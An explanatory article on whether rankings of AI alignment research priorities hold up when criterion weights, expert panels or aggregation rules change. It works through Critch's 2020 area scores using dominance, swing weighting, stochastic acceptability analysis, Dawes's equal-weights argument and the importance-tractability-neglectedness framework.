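# How stable are rankings of alignment research priorities when the weights, the panel or the scoring rule change?

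## What is a ranking of alignment research priorities, and what could change it?

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. A common definition also covers a system's goals and values, but Casper and Mindermann (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so current work deals in practice with behaviour alone. The field has many research areas, or agendas. Some researchers work on interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings to learn how it reaches its outputs. Others design oversight methods that would let a weaker supervisor check a stronger system, or build tests of whether a model can deceive its evaluators. A ranking of alignment research priorities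 orders a set of these areas from the one that most deserves the next dollar or year of work to the one that least deserves it. Most rankings also include neighbouring safety and security topics, such as protecting a model from theft.

People rank alignment research priorities because resources are scarce. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and outside researchers, names three obstacles to progress: too little money, too few trained researchers, and uncertainty about which directions reduce the most risk for a given effort. A ranking addresses only the uncertainty. Without one, the study argues, funders and newcomers risk following the most visible laboratories or the prevailing methods and crowding out lesser-known work that would achieve more. A grant officer with a fixed budget and a graduate student choosing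 a thesis topic both face this problem, but they need different things from a ranking.

A ranking helps its readers only if the order reflects real differences between the areas. If a modest change of method would have put another area first, readers can infer less from the published order than they might assume from the numbering.

### Four products that people call priorities

The simplest kind of ranking is one person's judgement. The AI researcher Andrew Critch assessed how much contributing to, or learning from, each of several existing AI research areas might reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A single author can apply one standard throughout, and readers know whose standard it is, but they cannot tell how far another informed author would agree.

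An expert survey combines the judgements of many people. O'Brien and colleagues collected ratings from 53 specialists on the importance and tractability (how readily extra money brings progress) of 105 areas, then ranked the areas by the product of the two average ratings.

A consensus document comes out of discussion and redrafting. The 2026 Singapore text has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Many of them met in May 2026, and its writers revised the draft over several rounds of comments. The title includes the word "priorities", but the text contains no scores or ranks. Casper and Mindermann group the research topics under four headings: risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and societal resilience, which covers preparing for failures and misuse that are not prevented.

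The document does mark some topics as more pressing than others. It calls three themes critical in light of the past year: preventing and absorbing misuse, the safety of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and evaluation and control methods for systems that resist oversight. A separate note for policymakers lists the directions that experts judge most urgent in each of seven policy domains, from cyber misuse to loss of control. These topics form a loose upper tier, with no order inside it and no stated rule for inclusion. The conclusion says that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritize the objectives. A hundred people can agree that a topic matters far more easily than they can agree that it matters more than another, and a document without ranks requires only the first kind of agreement.

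Funders express priorities by what they pay for. O'Brien and colleagues report that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas in a call for proposals that closed in April 2025. Spending is useful evidence of priorities because it costs the funder money, but it is hard to read as a ranking, since a large sum may mean only that the work is expensive.

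### The parts of a ranking

Anyone who produces an explicit ranking makes six choices, and a different choice at any of them can change the order.

A ranking starts with a list of areas, and someone has to decide where one area stops and the next begins. The 2025 edition of the Singapore document had three broad headings, and the 2026 edition raised societal resilience to a fourth. Respondents to the IAPS survey proposed 16 areas that its list of 105 had left out. An area missing from the list cannot be ranked, and an area that the organisers split into five narrow ones can rank differently from the same work listed under one name.

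The next part of a ranking is its criteria, the qualities on which each area receives a score. The wording of a criterion's definition matters as much as its name. For example, O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability in terms of what an extra $10 million could achieve in two years, and they acknowledge that this puts slower or more expensive research at a disadvantage.

The scores are the numbers that raters give each area on each criterion. A weight is the share of the total score that goes to one criterion, and the weights add up to 1. The panel is the group of people whose ratings or votes produce the ranking. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns scores or votes into one ranking, such as adding up weighted scores, multiplying average scores or counting votes.

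The effects of these choices can be hard to separate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about AI risks, not research areas. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth when experts in that domain rated its severity. Both the question and the group of raters changed, so either or both could have caused the gap.

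The effect of weights is easier to isolate, and two invented areas are enough to show it. Suppose that a panel scores areas A and B from 0 to 10 on importance and tractability. Area A gets 9 for importance and 4 for tractability; area B gets 6 and 8. If *w* is the weight on importance, the weight on tractability is 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

- A: 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*
- B: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

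| Weight on importance | Total for A | Total for B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 | A |

The two totals are equal when 4 + 5*w* = 8 − 2*w*, which gives *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. B leads below that weight, and A leads above it. With the same scores, someone who weights the criteria equally will rank B first, and someone who gives importance a weight of 0.6 will rank A first.

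The order reverses only because A scores higher on one criterion and B on the other. If B had scored 9 on importance, the same as A, and still 8 on tractability, it would have ranked ahead under any weighting that counted tractability. Weights therefore matter more in a real ranking when areas that do well on one criterion often do badly on another, and when their totals are close.

### What "stable" means and how to measure it

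A ranking, or one place in it, is stable if it stays the same under a stated range of changes. In the example, B's first place is stable for weights on importance from 0 up to 0.57 but not over the full range from 0 to 1, so calling it "stable" means little unless the range is given.

A ranking rarely stays exactly the same after any change, so analysts measure how much of the order remains. The standard measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. The rankings agree on a pair of items if both put the same item ahead. Tau is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 when agreements and disagreements are equal in number.

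Take four items in the order W, X, Y, Z. They form six pairs. If a second ranking runs X, W, Y, Z, the two rankings disagree on one pair (W and X) and agree on the other five, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping any other two neighbours gives the same figure, although the consequences for someone who reads only the top of the list are quite different:

| Second ranking | Kendall's tau | Does W keep first place? | Items shared by both top twos |
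|---|---|---|---|
| X, W, Y, Z | 0.67 | No | 2 |
| W, Y, X, Z | 0.67 | Yes | 1 |
| W, X, Z, Y | 0.67 | Yes | 2 |

Tau counts a swap at the bottom of a ranking the same as a swap at the top, which is a serious weakness on long lists. A list of 105 areas contains 5,460 pairs. If the areas ranked 1 to 10 traded places as a block with those ranked 11 to 20, only 100 pairs would reverse. Tau would still be 0.96, which suggests almost no change, even though every area in the top ten would have been replaced.

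Two simpler measures guard against this. Top-ten overlap is the number of areas that appear in the first ten places of both rankings, which is zero in the block swap just described. It should be judged against the length of the list, since two random orders of 105 areas share about one top-ten area on average, while two random orders of 20 areas share five. The other measure is whether the same area ranks first in both.

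Which measure matters depends on the decision. If a funder plans to give equal sums to the ten best areas, an area that drops from second place to seventh still gets the same money, but one that drops from tenth to eleventh loses its funding. Top-ten overlap is therefore nearly all that matters to this funder. The order within the ten also matters if the money runs out after four areas, or if the funder gives more to higher-ranked ones. The graduate student, who can write only one thesis, has most reason to ask whether first place holds, or at least whether a suitable area stays near the top.

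### The direct evidence

No published study appears to have tested whether a ranking of alignment research areas changes when the weights, panel or aggregation rule change. This is odd, because where the scores are public, testing different weights requires a spreadsheet but no new respondents.

Builders of AI model leaderboards already run such tests. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on investment-banking tasks, recalculates its model ranking under alternative criterion weights. Tau stayed at 0.944 or above, and no model moved more than one position. The paper also checks whether the same three models stayed on top, which is similar to top-ten overlap but for a shorter list.

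*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how language models shift register in response to prompts, is more instructive because its top group was stable but the order within that group was not. Its eight models form 28 pairs. Equal weights produced a tau of 0.929 against the published ranking, which corresponds to one reversed pair, and another set of weights produced 0.857, or two reversed pairs. The same four models came out on top under every composite rule tested. The order of the top three depended on the scoring, however. The published formula put one model first, while one of its component measures put another first, and the uncertainty ranges around their scores overlapped heavily. The results are therefore reliable enough for funding the top four models, but not for picking the single best one. We can't assume the same holds for research areas, because these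 leaderboards rest on measured performance, while a ranking of areas rests on opinions about work that nobody has done yet.

The nearest thing to a direct test in the alignment field is Sempere (2022), *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, which asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine grants, looking back after several years. The design called for each participant to use two methods. In one, they compared grants two at a time, and an app turned their answers, which could be inconsistent, into a single scale. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant from the same category, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They then saw both sets of results, gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

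The same participant often gave contradictory estimates under the two methods. In many cases, their 90% confidence intervals for one grant did not even overlap, which surprised Sempere. The estimates changed even though the person, the grants and the quantity being estimated stayed the same and only the way of asking differed. These results call for some caution because the tools were experimental, one participant called the second method painful to fill in, and many of the intervals were probably too narrow, which makes a failure to overlap more likely.

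After the discussion the participants mostly agreed, in the lenient sense that their intervals overlapped. For one grant, one researcher's final interval ran from −16 to 54 and another's from 41 to 124, so the two overlapped even though only the first researcher allowed that the grant might have done harm. Researchers whose intervals overlap can still rank the grants differently.

Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since either shared information or social pressure could have produced it. The participants were also friends or colleagues whose judgement the organiser trusted, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Sempere proposed having a separate group, or one other person of known good judgement, estimate the same grants independently and comparing the results, but the experiment did not include this step.

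## How can one test whether a ranking depends on the weights?

The methods for testing whether a ranking depends on its weights come from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the study of how to choose between options when objectives conflict. Some can be done by hand in a minute, while others involve drawing thousands of random weightings and counting how often each option ranks first.

One small table is enough to show how they all work. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten established research areas out of 10 on the following qualities, among others:

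- Helpfulness (H) is how far the likely uses of an area's results would reduce existential risk. Harmful uses count against it.
- Educational value (E) is how much more effective a researcher who cares about existential risk would become by learning the area.
- Neglect (N) is how far technical progress in the area falls short of what Critch thinks it needs. The amount of attention an area gets does not enter into it.

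Critch scored neglect for 2015 and 2020, and forecast it for 2030. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and gave almost no weight to other researchers' opinions in choosing them. They are also six years old, so the table is useful as history and as a test case, but not as advice for today. Critch listed the areas from least to most socially complex and gave no weights or totals. The totals, thresholds and percentages below are new calculations from the published scores.

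| Research area | H | E | N (2020) | Total | N (2030) | Total with 2030 neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 | 7 | 18 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 3 | 16 |
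| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 4 | 18 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 18 | 5 | 16 |

The leading areas include agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents; computational social choice, the design of procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision; and accountability research, the search for ways to make AI systems and the companies behind them answerable for what the systems do.

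### What a weight means

The basic model in MCDA is the weighted sum, the method that gave the totals for areas A and B earlier. With weights *h*, *e* and *n* on Critch's three criteria, an area's total is:

total = *h*H + *e*E + *n*N

Equal weights give the same order as the plain totals in the table. Interpretability comes first with 20 points, one point ahead of agent foundations and computational social choice. If helpfulness gets half the weight and the other criteria a quarter each, interpretability still leads, but agent foundations drops from joint second to fifth, behind human-robot interaction.

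If helpfulness has a weight of 0.5 and educational value 0.25, one point of helpfulness is worth two points of educational value. Agent foundations trails interpretability by five points on helpfulness and leads it by two on each of the other two criteria, so its total minus interpretability's is −5*h* + 2*e* + 2*n*, where *h*, *e* and *n* are the weights. Because the weights sum to 1, this equals 2 − 7*h*. Agent foundations is therefore ahead whenever helpfulness weighs less than 2/7, or about 0.29, however the remaining weight is divided. Equal weighting gives helpfulness 0.33, only slightly above that threshold.

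A weight sets how much a point on one criterion counts against a point on another, so it has a clear meaning only if the size of a point on each scale is defined. People who set weights often ask only how important each criterion sounds. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) rejects this practice as invalid. For example, people may give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even though the best and worst options barely differ on it. Parnell and Trainor (2009) make the same argument about engineering studies. They write that a weight depends on the range of the scores as well as on importance, but that many analysts who don't know the theory consider only importance.

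Swing weighting corrects for this by basing each criterion's weight on how much a move from its worst score to its best would be worth. The decision-maker first rescales each criterion so that its worst score is 0 and its best is 100. In Critch's table, the original scores run from 1 to 8 for helpfulness, 3 to 8 for educational value and 1 to 8 for 2020 neglect. The decision-maker then imagines an area with the worst score on all three criteria, and three variants of it, each raised to the best score on a single criterion. They rank the variants, give the most attractive one a rating of 100 and rate the other two against it. Dividing each rating by the sum of all three gives weights that add up to 1.

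Suppose someone rates the swing in helpfulness at 100, the swing in neglect at 60 and the swing in educational value at 40, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the rescaled scores, interpretability gets 83.4, computational social choice 76.0 and accountability 75.7. With the same weights on Critch's original scores, interpretability gets 7.0, accountability 6.7 and computational social choice 6.4. Accountability and computational social choice swap places because the weights are applied to different scales. Readers can't check a ranking if its weights are published without the scale they belong to. Rescaling also takes its end points from the areas on the list, so removing one area can change the order of the others.

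The weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between two criteria does not depend on an option's score on a third. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to watch for people who hesitate over a trade-off because "it depends" on another criterion. Critch's criteria probably fail this test. If a funder were asked how much educational value to give up for an extra point of neglect, they could reasonably answer that it depends on whether the area helps at all, since neglect does not make a useless area worth funding.

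### Comparisons that need no weights

Computational social choice scores 7, 7 and 5 on the three criteria, and human-robot interaction scores 6, 7 and 4. Computational social choice dominates human-robot interaction because it scores higher on two criteria and the same on the third, so no set of weights can put human-robot interaction ahead. Five more areas are each dominated by at least one other: out-of-distribution robustness, multi-agent reinforcement learning, preference learning, side-effect minimisation and fairness. Only the remaining four areas (agent foundations, interpretability, computational social choice and accountability) can come first.

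Dominance settles 25 of the 45 pairs in the table. A debate about weights can affect only the other 20.

Some of these results would also survive a large change in the scores. Critch gave out-of-distribution robustness, which aims to keep systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training, only 1 for helpfulness because he thought progress would mostly let companies deploy AI sooner. Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that companies trade reliability off against other qualities, such as speed, so better techniques would also make the deployed systems more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that progress mainly leads to earlier deployment. Their disagreement has little bearing on which area ranks first. The helpfulness score would have to rise from 1 to 9 before the area escaped dominance, and even a 10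 would bring its total only to 17. The case against human-robot interaction is much weaker, since that area would escape dominance with one more point for educational value.

An area that has been ruled out of first place may still merit funding. The Government Analysis Function warns against discarding dominated options while cost is missing from the criteria, because an option that is worse on every count may be much cheaper. Critch's table does not include costs. A funder who supports several areas may also want to include a dominated one. Human-robot interaction, for example, is dominated but ranks fifth at equal weights, ahead of five other areas.

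Dominance also depends on which criteria a reader counts. A funder who cares about results, but not about what researchers learn along the way, could set the weight on educational value to zero. Accountability then dominates interpretability, because the two tie on helpfulness and accountability is more neglected. Accountability ranks first for this funder unless helpfulness weighs less than 1/6, in which case agent foundations ranks first. A student who gives educational value more than half the weight will place computational social choice above interpretability, however the remaining weight is divided. Interpretability leads at equal weights, but neither reader would put it first, even though both accept all of Critch's scores.

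### How far a weight can move

An analyst with particular weights in mind can calculate a stability interval for each one, which is the range within which that weight can change without altering the ranking. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2013) credits the idea to Mareschal. Analysts can also calculate the range within which the top-ranked option stays the same.

The table below starts from equal weights of 0.33. One weight moves, and the other two share the remainder equally.

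| Weight that moves | Lowest value with interpretability first | Highest value with interpretability first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Educational value | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 2020 neglect | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Interpretability stays first however much the weight on helpfulness increases, although accountability ties with it if helpfulness takes all the weight. If the weight on helpfulness falls by about 0.05, agent foundations ranks first instead, and few people could defend their weights to that precision.

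The full order is even more sensitive to the weights. Agent foundations and computational social choice tie at equal weights, and any change to the weight on helpfulness breaks the tie, so the full ranking holds only at equal weights. At a helpfulness weight of 0.375, accountability also overtakes agent foundations.

Moving one weight at a time can miss the effect of several small changes together. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (Greco and Słowiński, 2024) gives an example in which a dean compares five students on four subjects. The dean sets central weights, lets every weight vary by up to 15% of its central value, and checks whether one student stays ahead of another throughout. If the criteria in Critch's scores start with equal weights, a 15% band lets the weight on helpfulness fall to 0.283, just below the 2/7 threshold under which agent foundations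 can overtake interpretability. A 14% band keeps interpretability first throughout. If helpfulness starts with half the weight and the other criteria with a quarter each, interpretability stays first throughout the 15% band.

The verdict at equal weights therefore turns on one percentage point in the width of the band, which the analyst chose.

### Counting the weightings that favour each area

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) finds which weightings would make each option the best, so it does not need a starting set of weights. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (*SMAA*, 1998) designed it for groups of decision-makers, who do not have to state their preferences.

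*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A computer draws a set of weights at random from all those allowed, calculates each option's total and ranks the options, then repeats this many times. The fraction of draws in which an option comes first is its first-rank share, or first-rank acceptability index. The average of the weights that put it first is its central weight vector, which represents the weights of a typical supporter of that option.

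With three criteria and fixed scores, a research area's first-rank share can be calculated with geometry instead of simulation. Accountability, for example, beats interpretability when *n* > 3*e* and agent foundations when 5*h* > 5*e* + *n*. Whenever the first condition holds, it also beats computational social choice. If *h* is plotted on one axis and *e* on the other, with *n* = 1 − *h* − *e*, all possible weightings fill a right-angled triangle with an area of 1/2. Those that put accountability first fill a smaller triangle with corners at (1/6, 0), (1, 0) and (2/7, 5/28). Its area is 1/2 × 5/6 × 5/28, or 25/336. Dividing by 1/2 gives a first-rank share of 25/168, or about 15%.

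The same method gives the shares of the other three areas:

| Area | First-rank share | Central weight on H | Central weight on E | Central weight on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 45% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Interpretability | 34% | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Accountability | 15% | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Computational social choice | 6% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Agent foundations ranks first most often, which is surprising because it scores only 3 for helpfulness. The central weights, which describe each area's typical supporter, explain why. The typical supporter of agent foundations gives helpfulness about an eighth of the total weight, which is strange for someone who aims to reduce existential risk. The typical supporter of interpretability gives it more than half.

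Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, extended the method from first place to every rank, which changes the comparison on Critch's scores. Interpretability finishes in the top two under 67% of weightings, and agent foundations, which rarely finishes second, does so under 51%.

Head-to-head comparisons favour interpretability too. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) defines the pairwise winning index, alongside the rank shares, as the fraction of weightings under which one option beats another. Interpretability beats every other area under more than half of the weightings, including agent foundations under 51% and both accountability and computational social choice under 75%. It ranks first less often than agent foundations because accountability and computational social choice rank first under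 some of the weightings where it would otherwise have won.

### Should every weighting count?

One objection to these percentages is that they treat every weighting as equally likely. About 19% of the weightings give helpfulness less than a tenth of the total, and helpfulness has the largest weight in only a third of them. Hardly anyone who uses a table about existential risk would choose weights like that, so arguably they should not influence the result.

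Treating all sets of weights as equally likely gives each criterion the same average weight, so the result depends on how the analyst has divided the criteria. If someone counted 2015 neglect and 2020 neglect as separate criteria, the average weight on neglect would rise from a third to a half, even though nobody had decided that neglect matters more. Arcidiacono and colleagues acknowledge that analysts generally assume equal probabilities and that the assumption need not be true.

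Defenders of SMAA can reply that treating all weightings as equally likely is only a starting point for people who know nothing about the right weights, and that most people know something. A decision-maker who can't name exact weights may still be sure that helpfulness should count for more than either of the other two criteria. The analyst then discards every weighting inconsistent with this and recalculates the shares. Agent foundations and computational social choice can no longer come first. Interpretability comes first in 11/14 of the remaining weightings, or 79%, and accountability in 3/14, or 21%.

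Specifying the full order of the weights constrains the result further. If helpfulness counts for at least as much as educational value, and educational value for at least as much as neglect, interpretability comes first under every such weighting. If neglect outranks educational value instead, interpretability comes first under 4/7 of the weightings and accountability under 3/7. The remaining uncertainty about first place is then mostly about whether a reader cares more about neglect or educational value, which is far easier for a funder to answer than what the three exact weights should be.

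Decision-makers can also supply information about the options themselves. Suppose a funder is confident that interpretability should rank above agent foundations, but unsure about everything else. On Critch's scores, helpfulness must then weigh more than 2/7, and the shares become 66% for interpretability, 25% for accountability and 9% for computational social choice. Arcidiacono and colleagues also use such comparisons to assign probabilities to weightings. Their method finds one weighting that fits the decision-maker's judgements and gives other weightings lower probability the further they are from it. A funder that infers weights from its judgements about options may simply reproduce its existing preferences, so at least some of the comparisons should involve areas in which it has no stake.

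Changing the criteria can change a ranking, however tightly the weights are restricted. Critch forecast that interpretability's neglect score would fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030. If the 2030 neglect scores replace the 2020 scores, interpretability drops at equal weights from first to joint third with human-robot interaction and accountability. Agent foundations and computational social choice tie for first. The table below shows how the first-rank shares change.

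| Allowed weightings | Agent foundations | Interpretability | Accountability | Computational social choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2020 neglect | 45% | 34% | 15% | 6% |
| Helpfulness largest, 2020 neglect | 0% | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| All, 2030 neglect | 51% | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| Helpfulness largest, 2030 neglect | 0% | 30% | 42% | 28% |

One plausible restriction nearly settles first place with 2020 neglect, but with 2030 neglect it leaves three areas in contention, none with a majority. The best date to use depends on when the work will produce results. A funder of a one-year project should probably use current neglect, while a student starting a doctorate has more reason to look several years ahead.

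### Are equal weights a safe default?

Many rankings use equal weights, which avoids the problem of choosing them. The classic defence of this practice is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which compares "proper" models, whose weights come from fitting past outcomes as closely as possible, with "improper" ones, whose weights come from intuition, chance or equal weighting.

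One of the comparisons used records of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon to predict how the faculty would later rate them. The predictors were a standard test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, although Dawes could use committee ratings for only 23 students. Predictions using weights fitted to one part of the data and tested on another correlated at 0.38 with the faculty ratings, and predictions using equal weights correlated at 0.48.

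Dawes and a colleague also built 10,000 models with random weights for each of five data sets, fixing only the direction of each criterion so that a better score always raised the prediction. At Oregon the random models averaged 0.39, twice the committee's figure. Equal weights beat the random average in all five data sets, and they beat the fitted weights in three of the four where both figures were available.

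These results arise partly because weights fitted to small samples are unreliable. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 observations per criterion to do better than equal ones. Weights close to the best ones also produce almost the same predictions. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it.

Dawes recommended equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which criteria matter and in which direction. Rankings of research areas fit that description, since nobody has a record of how much past work in each area reduced existential risk. Dawes gave an example from Denver in the 1970s, when the city's police wanted a new bullet and policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics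 experts score the candidate bullets and gave the three criteria equal weights. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it.

However, the defence requires, among other things, that the criteria not be negatively correlated. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated criteria, X and Y, where the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the totals correlate at (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*). This falls to 0.50 at *r* = −0.5 and to zero at *r* = −0.8.

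Across Critch's ten areas, all three pairs of criteria are positively correlated: 0.11 between helpfulness and educational value, 0.50 between helpfulness and neglect, and 0.35 between educational value and neglect. The order of the whole list should therefore be fairly robust to changes in the weights. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.25 to 0.4, with the other two weights kept equal to each other, reverses only three of the 45 pairs of areas, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.87.

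The three reversed pairs all involve agent foundations, which falls from first place to fourth. Among the four areas that can come first, helpfulness has a correlation of −0.71 with educational value and −0.65 with neglect. Such negative correlations are to be expected at the top of a list. Once the dominated areas are removed, any area that is better than another on one criterion must be worse on a second, so weights matter most among the leaders. The Denver case had the same structure. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were undominated and that any weighting would have chosen one of them. Equal weights are reasonable for separating strong candidates from weak ones, but they help much less in choosing between the strong ones.

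Dawes's other condition concerns scale. Before applying equal weights, the analyst must standardise each criterion by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Otherwise the criterion with the widest spread has the most influence. Critch's helpfulness scores vary more than the other two sets, so using them unadjusted gives helpfulness extra influence. Three ways of treating the criteria "equally" lead to these results:

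| Scores that get equal weights | Equivalent weight on Critch's original helpfulness scores | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores out of 10 | 0.33 | Interpretability (20) | Agent foundations and computational social choice (19) |
| Rescaled from 0 to 100 | 0.29 | Interpretability (77) | Agent foundations (76) |
| Standardised | 0.25 | Agent foundations (2.79) | Interpretability (2.40) |

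An analyst who cites Dawes in support of equal weights should use the standardised scores, and on those scores interpretability loses its lead.

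## Do importance, tractability and neglectedness need weights at all?

Critch's criteria measure different things, so combining them requires weights. The importance-tractability-neglectedness framework comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its three factors multiply together to give the good done by an extra dollar, so someone who knew their true values would need no weights. But published scores for alignment research only roughly approximate those values, so the scoring reintroduces weights.

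### How the units cancel

The fullest public account is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". The factors are:

- Importance: the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability: the percentage points solved for each 1% increase in the resources going to the problem.
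- Neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents. It is large when current spending is small.

Written as fractions, they multiply as follows:

good / dollar = (good / points solved) × (points solved / % increase) × (% increase / dollar)

"Points solved" and "% increase" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Suppose solving a problem completely would do 10,000 units of good, or 100 units per percentage point. Funders spend $10 million on it, and a 1% increase would solve another 0.2 points. One dollar is 0.00001% of $10 million, so the good done per dollar is 100 × 0.2 × 0.00001, or 0.0002 units. Calculating it directly gives the same result, because an extra $100,000 solves 0.2 points, which are worth 20 units, or 0.0002 units per dollar.

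In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave a version for very small increases in work: d*V*/d*W* = d*V*/d*S* × d*S*/(d*W*/*W*) × 1/*W*, where *V* is value, *S* is the share of the problem solved and *W* is the work done so far. He called the step mathematically trivial, since it only adds terms that cancel, but he thought the separate terms were easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, because problems differ so much in size and funding. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the scores can be added. Dawes recommended equal weights as a default, but here they follow from the algebra, and unequal weights would give the wrong answer.

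Even with correct weights, the totals are imprecise. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a lead of four points or more but treats three or less as closer to a toss-up, even though three points is a 32-fold difference. A simple calculation suggests this caution is about right. If every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, a measured lead of three points will favour the wrong problem about 11% of the time, and a lead of four about 5%. Alignment areas competing for the same budget may well be closer together than that.

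### Where weights can still enter

Two invented research areas show what a weight can and can't do in a product.

| | Area C | Area D |
|---|---|---|
| Good done if solved | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 2% | 6% |
| Current spending | $20 million | $5 million |
| Good done per extra $1 million | 1.0 | 2.4 |

A funder who thinks importance deserves three times the weight might multiply it by three. The products for C and D become 3.0 and 7.2, so D is still 2.4 times as good as C. Multiplying a factor by a constant raises every area's product by the same proportion, so it cannot change the order.

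A weight affects the order only if it is an exponent. If the funder squares importance, C scores about twice as high as the other area. The two areas tie when the exponent is 1.54. An exponent becomes an ordinary weight on logarithmic scores, because the logarithm of *I*² is twice the logarithm of *I*.

Squaring importance gives 100 times the credit to an area that would do ten times the good. The result no longer measures good done per dollar, so a funder who wants to do the most good has no reason to use it. Exponents below 1 are easier to justify. When estimates of a factor are noisy, the highest are probably too high and the lowest too low, so a careful analyst would pull them towards the average. If half of the variation in the logarithmic importance scores is noise, the right exponent on importance is 0.5, and D's lead over C grows from 2.4 times to 5.4 times.

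People can also introduce an exponent without noticing. Suppose a rater takes "tractability" to mean progress per extra dollar, as many people would. That quantity already depends on current spending, because the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth. Multiplying by neglectedness as well counts neglectedness twice, which is the same as squaring it. D receives a quarter of C's funding, so its lead over C grows from 2.4 times to 9.6 times. The IAPS survey defined tractability this way, which is one reason its ranking can reasonably leave neglectedness out.

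According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours originally scored solvability qualitatively, which left no unit to cancel, so it had to redefine solvability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

Rescaling the criteria also introduces weights. The 80,000 Hours scoring tables cover eight factors of ten for scale, six for neglectedness and four for solvability. If someone rescales each score to run from 0 to 100 and adds the three, the full range of solvability, a 10,000-fold difference, counts as much as the full range of scale, a 100-million-fold difference. Weights of 8/18, 6/18 and 4/18 (0.44, 0.33 and 0.22) would correct this. These are swing weights, but they come from the widths of the ranges, not from anyone's preferences.

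Tractability may deserve even less weight. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the tractability of most problems varies by only two factors of ten if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources achieves about the same amount. With that range, the weights would be 0.50 for scale, 0.38 for neglectedness and 0.13 for tractability.

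Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion by modelling problems of unknown difficulty. In the model's simplest form, tractability is *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the spending so far and *p* is the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches *y*. He applied it to nuclear fusion, with annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. An extra dollar returns about $22. If total spending must reach 10,000 times its current level for the same chance of success, the return is about $11, so raising the spending estimate a hundredfold only halves the return. The argument fails for problems that are impossible, or that nobody could solve soon however much was spent.

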